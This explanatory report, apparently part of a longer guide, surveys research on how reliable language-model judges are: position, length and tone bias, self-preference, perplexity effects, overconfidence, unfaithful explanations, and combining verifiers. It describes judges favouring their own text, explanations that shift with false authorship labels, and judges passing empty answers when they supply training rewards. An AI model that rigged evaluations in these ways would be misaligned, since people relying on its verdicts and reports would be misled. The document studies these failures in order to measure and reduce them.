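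On MT-Bench's opening questions, GPT-4 and a human rater agreed 85% of the time when both picked a winner, and two human raters agreed 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. These figures exclude ties, including cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. With ties counted, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people, and guessing would give 33%. Agreement rose from about 70% for closely matched models to almost 100% for models far apart in quality. It is probably nearer the low end of that range when a judge chooses among several outputs of one generator.

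In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. Besides MT-Bench, they used JudgeBench, which labels answers by objective correctness, and RewardBench, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. The table shows how often some of the judges matched the label. The last column shows how many percentage points the first answer's share of wins on MT-Bench was from 50%.

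| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 94.3% | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 94.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 94.0% | 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 88.3% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 89.2% | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 82.9% | 19.2 |

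On MT-Bench, the best judges of 2026 score about the same as GPT-4 did in 2023. People agree with each other only about 81% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement, so MT-Bench no longer separates good judges from mediocre ones, though JudgeBench does. When *JudgeBench* (2024) introduced the test, a GPT-4o judge scored 56.57%, and scores have since risen to 96.4%. Part of the rise comes from a different scoring procedure, because GPT-4o reached 66.7% in the 2026 tests, but the rest is real improvement. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which might do better with it on.

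They recommend reporting Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro's κ on MT-Bench was only 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between this and its 84.9% agreement to chance agreement, but that explanation seems incomplete. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 84.9% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.77. A κ of 0.511 corresponds to 67% agreement, close to the 66% that GPT-4 reached in 2023 with ties included. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% figure excludes. Developers whose judge can answer "tie" need to know which of the two figures a benchmark reports.

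Judges' rankings also change from test to test. When ranked by κ, Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. A judge can be good at predicting which answer people like and still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Order and repeated runs

To test for order bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each opening question and showed them to judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The test was deliberately hard, since some pairs were nearly impossible to tell apart.

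Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated such tests in October 2026 on seven language-model judges, five of them from 2026. They also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. For each bias, they changed one feature that should not matter and counted the verdicts that changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt twice. If swapping the answers changes 10 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 4, the effect is 6 percentage points.

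Swapping the order of the answers shifted the 2026 judges' results by at most 6 points, compared with 37 and 21 points for two older judges. All eight typed decision models still had an order bias, of up to 24 points, although most are language models fine-tuned to return probabilities. Every prompt told the judges to ignore the order.

Repeating a question doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias in Norman and colleagues' tests, yet gave almost identical verdicts each time it saw the same pair in the same order. Averaging can also hide order effects, because a judge that favors whichever answer comes first in some pairs and whichever comes second in equally many others will show no position bias on average. Norman and colleagues therefore also counted how often swapping the answers reversed a verdict. The median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and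 17% on JudgeBench.

A judge's verdict on the same input can also vary randomly between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge sampled at temperature 1 agreed with itself 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. Averaging repeated runs reduces a judge's disagreement with itself but not the disagreement between judges.

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time, and to count a win only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the number of judge calls. Averaging the two probabilities also cancels the bias, and it changed the typed decision models' accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. A verifier that scores one text at a time has no order bias, but Zheng and colleagues expected such scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

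### Length, tone and citations

Some early language-model judges rewarded padding. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%.

By 2026 the bias toward longer answers had weakened or reversed. In all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between verdict and difference in length was at most about 0.01. Their test used only one prompt and one measure, and a correlation near zero could also come from a judge that favors length in some answers and penalizes it in others. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of the 2026 judges they tested switched away from it noticeably often.

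Tone is still a problem. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the accuracy of a typical typed decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language-model judges were also sensitive to tone. Their accuracy on math and science questions was 94% to 98% with the original answers and 77% to 84% across all the tests that changed padding or tone. Some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable, because both answers to each question were correct and differed only in clarity, and an angry or padded rewrite may be less clear. Human ratings of the rewrites would show how much of the effect is bias.

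Adding an invented citation to an answer made the typical typed decision model less likely to choose it. The model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, which could easily look like good judgment, but fell to 41% when the citation was on the better one. A developer who tests a judge should therefore add each irrelevant feature to both good and bad outputs.

An earlier test, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), found severe bias of many kinds in most of the judges it tested, even generally capable ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

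### Approving wrong answers

Zheng and colleagues also showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math problems, in both orders, and counted how often it called a wrong answer correct. This happened in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately, but the proposed answer misled it. Telling it to work out its own solution first cut the failures to 6, though it often copied the mistake it was supposed to check. Failures fell to 3 when GPT-4 solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference.

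The high JudgeBench scores suggest that this weakness has shrunk considerably in the best models. Judges also notice faulty reasoning more reliably than the older results imply. When Lukassen and colleagues inserted faulty reasoning into the better answer, the typical typed decision model's probability for that answer fell by 0.83 on average.

If a judge uses its own solution as the reference and that solution is wrong, a correct answer will look like an error. RubricRefine similarly rewrote correct tool calls to match faulty documentation. A reference answer written by an expert avoids this problem but is rarely available for new questions. Judges that supply training rewards have also passed answers with no content, and retraining the judges on such cases helps.

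### Favoring their own text

Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4, acting as a judge, gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. They had too little data to tell whether this was self-preference. Some judges also favored other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, defined a measure. They took pairs in which the judge had written one of the answers and compared how often it agreed with people in two situations:

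$$\text{Bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people prefer own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people prefer other}).$$

As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred GPT-4's own answer and in 42.5% of the pairs where they preferred the other answer. Its bias is the difference between these rates, 0.52. In one of those pairs, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave the list. GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, and when it judged the pair, it preferred its own answer.

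The figure of 0.52 may overstate the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in about seven of every eight pairs, so the pairs it lost may often have been close, and even an unbiased judge agrees with people less often on close pairs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids much of this problem by comparing each judge's ranking of its own answer with outside judges' rankings of the same answer. Every judge still ranked its own answer more favorably than the outside judges did.

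The evidence conflicts on whether hiding the authors' names from judges helps. In the medical study, revealing the names reduced self-preference by about 8%, so hiding them would not have helped. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels strongly affected scores. In one comparison, judges' own text scored 5.16 on average when labeled as theirs and 4.60 when labeled as another model's. Text by other models scored 5.09 and 4.52 under the same two labels. Changing the label moved the score by more than half a point, while changing the true author moved it by less than a tenth. Hiding names is easy and prevents that error, but it doesn't stop a judge from favoring a familiar style.

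Rubrics haven't eliminated self-preference either. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias in the medical study, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in judges that followed a rubric. These findings are compatible with the large gains from RubricRefine's checklists, because a specific check can expose a missing tool call even if the judge favors its own style.

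A judge from another company at least never grades its own text. The judge should also come from a different model family than the generator, because earlier studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favor related models and models that behave similarly.

### Low perplexity and high ratings

Wataoka and colleagues proposed that judges favor their own text because it is predictable to them. They took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' responses, and computed each answer's perplexity under the judge. Then they grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity and compared the judge's choices with the human votes.

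Four of the six open models in the main analysis favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and so did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a further test. For most judges, the preference was about equally strong whether or not they had written one of the answers. Models usually give their own text low perplexity, so a general preference for predictable text could look like self-preference.

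Wataoka and colleagues could not run the analysis on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available. One of the six models, oasst-pythia-12b, clearly preferred low perplexity but slightly undervalued its own answers, so predictability can't be the whole explanation for that model.

Later work gives stronger evidence for the preference than for the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter judge on answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in its preference. The judge also preferred English to Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

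The April 2026 rubric study looked only at the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable. If perplexity were the cause, self-preference should have disappeared there. The study measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no bias. The ratio was 1.48 on coding tasks and 1.03 on health questions, so perplexity might explain nearly all of the bias on health questions but not on code. On code, the bias was strongest, at 1.88, for outputs that the judge recognized as its own.

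Ratings can also correlate with perplexity when the judge wrote none of the texts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models. Llama 3.3 70B rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, including surprise, originality and overall creativity. Perplexity correlated negatively with all 11 ratings, so even for surprise, the judge tended to give slightly higher ratings to stories whose words were easier to predict.

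Human raters scored the two groups about equally for creativity, with averages of 3.16 for the human stories and 3.27 for the AI stories. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a perfect 5. This makes the correlation between perplexity and the judge's ratings hard to interpret. If AI stories have lower perplexity and the judge rates them higher for some other reason, the pooled stories will show a negative correlation even if perplexity has no effect on the ratings. Within the AI stories the correlation was very weakly positive, though the judge's ratings hardly varied. Within the human stories it was again mostly negative, which is better evidence of a real link.

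The human ratings have a weakness too. Participants could read the stories in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so many raters may have compared AI stories with machine translations of human ones. This would make the two groups seem more alike.

Because of this link, a likelihood filter used alongside a judge may catch fewer errors than expected. In the earlier 1,000-output example, the judge passes 40 of the 200 bad outputs. Suppose a perplexity filter passes half of all bad outputs. If the two checks make independent errors, 20 bad outputs pass both. But if the judge passed the 40 because they were fluent and predictable, the filter may pass all 40.

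No source measures this overlap directly. It is probably largest when the same model judges the output and computes its perplexity, because Wataoka and colleagues studied that combination. A developer can estimate the overlap by having people label a sample of accepted outputs and checking whether the bad ones have unusually low perplexity. The overlap is limited, since three of the four judges that Franca and Tong tried recognized word lists and other nonsense to which GPT-2 assigned low perplexity.

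### Overconfidence

Many providers don't return token probabilities, so Norman and colleagues could not test their judges' calibration. Typed decision models always return a probability. One such model, Solar Decide, had an average confidence of 90% on a set of preference questions but was right only 67% of the time. The best-calibrated model's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 7 points on average. These results may not hold for a judge that writes out its reasoning first. Some of the rejected answers may have been as good as the preferred ones, which would make the models look more overconfident than they are.

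Platt scaling can correct the average overconfidence. Sending uncertain verdicts to a better checker catches many of the unstable ones. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, an irrelevant change reversed 30% of the verdicts with confidence below 0.6 and only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or a citation on the better answer often reversed confident verdicts as well. A system with two thresholds would accept many of these errors without a second check. Better-calibrated models were also no less biased.

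### Reasons that don't explain the verdict

A system that repairs text passes the judge's reasons to the generator, so those reasons need to describe real faults. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether irrelevant information changes a judge's reasons. One model wrote two summaries with the same content in different words, and five judges, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared them. In some comparisons, labels claimed that a language model had written one summary and an older summarization program had written the other.

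The judges' explanations changed with the labels even when the verdict stayed the same. Some judges' explanations used wording that fitted the label, so a reader would have seen a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the texts.

Tapwal and colleagues compared three ways of judging. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In the second, the judge was told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, the judge wrote notes with quotations on each criterion, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, which could no longer be changed. The table gives the range over the five judges. In the second column of results, the judge saw false labels first and then the true ones. In the last column, one summary contained padding, and the figure is the share of explanations whose wording favored the padded summary.

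| Method | Recognized equal summaries as a tie | Changed verdict when labels changed | Explanations that favored the padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | about 0% | 76–85% | 30–55% |
| Criteria first | 71–84% | 76–82% | 48–70% |
| Fixed evidence first | 82–94% | 5–22% | 15–26% |

Listing criteria helped the judges recognize ties but made their explanations more susceptible to padding, perhaps because a judge can find more to praise as "complete" in a longer text. Fixing the evidence first did best in all three tests. Part of its advantage may come from the judges calling more pairs a tie, because a judge that declares a tie is hard to sway. The models were small, the tests covered only summaries, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. DeepSeekMath-V2's second verifier, which checks whether reported faults exist, addresses the same problem more directly.

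### Judges on unfamiliar text

A judge's accuracy on one collection of text may not carry over to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges that decide whether a model's response is harmful. Such judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets. The study used them to grade responses that several models gave during deliberate attempts to defeat the models' safety training, and compared the verdicts with 6,642 human labels.

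In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, many of the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Moving the threshold did not help. For one judge, the AUROC on one model's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the type of attempt, so its scores were poor at ranking harmful responses above harmless ones.

The test set makes the judges look worse than they would on all responses. It contains only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered about 78% of them harmless. Plain refusals, which any judge would classify correctly, were mostly missing. But a second judge in a filtering system often receives this kind of selection.

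The judges were sometimes almost unanimous and wrong, so their agreement did not guarantee a correct judgment. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges had misclassified.

### Combining several judges

Judges from different model families should not all favor the same author, but they can share other errors. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, language-model judges and typed decision models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. They also cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which language models repeated about 96% of one typed decision model's most confident wrong answers. A vote among such judges therefore does little to correct the errors they share.

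A weighted combination of judges can give less influence to the poor ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Weaver, which combines up to 33 judges and reward models without training on a large labeled set. Weaver converts each score to a pass or a fail, drops verifiers that appear uninformative, and estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree.

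The estimate rests on the assumption that, once it is known whether an answer is correct, the verifiers' errors are independent. Let p be the share of correct answers, and let verifier i pass correct answers with probability $a_i$ and wrong ones with probability $b_i$. The assumption then implies that the covariance of two verifiers' verdicts, which measures how much they agree beyond chance, is

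$$\mathrm{Cov}(S_i, S_j) = p(1-p)(a_i - b_i)(a_j - b_j).$$

Suppose half the answers are correct. Verifier A passes 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones, while B and C each pass 60% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The covariance between A's verdicts and those of either other verifier is 0.0175, but between B's and C's it is only 0.0025. This difference shows that A is the most informative. Weaver fits such relations for all pairs at once. It needs human labels only to estimate p, and uses about 1% of the data to do so.

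It then combines the verdicts by Bayes' rule. If A passes an answer and B and C reject it, the odds that it is correct are 4.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.88, or a probability of 74%, although a simple vote would have rejected it.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question and used several methods to select one. The table gives average accuracy on four tests of math, science and general knowledge.

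| Selection | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Highest average score from ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect selector | 91.9% |

Weaver's gain over the simple average in the table came partly from its weights and partly from having more verifiers. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver was ahead by 2.4 to 10.1 points. Weaver used far more compute than a majority vote, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate its scores kept about 98% of Weaver's performance and would be much more practical as a filter.

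Weaver's main weakness is its independence assumption. If B and C both favor predictable text, they will agree for a reason unrelated to correctness, and Weaver will overestimate the accuracy of both. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of additional verifiers partly to biases that the models share on hard questions. A combination that includes perplexity scores could have the same problem.

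### Correcting error rates with human labels

Human labels on a random sample can correct an estimate of how many outputs are bad, even if the judge makes many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the share of outputs that a judge flags by the share of flagged outputs that people confirm. In the 1,000-output example, the judge flags 24%, and two thirds of those are bad, which gives 16%, while the true share is 20%. The calculation misses the 40 bad outputs that the judge passed, so the developer also needs labels for some unflagged outputs.

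With both kinds of label, the developer can estimate the judge's chance t of flagging a bad output and its chance f of flagging a good one. If the judge flags a share m of all outputs, the share of bad ones is

$$\frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

In the example, this is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The correction becomes less reliable as the judge gets closer to random guessing. If it flags 55% of bad outputs and 50% of good ones, a flagged share of 51% implies that 20% of outputs are bad, and 52% implies 40%. The labels also have to come from the same generator and the same kind of prompt as the outputs, because both t and f can change with the text.
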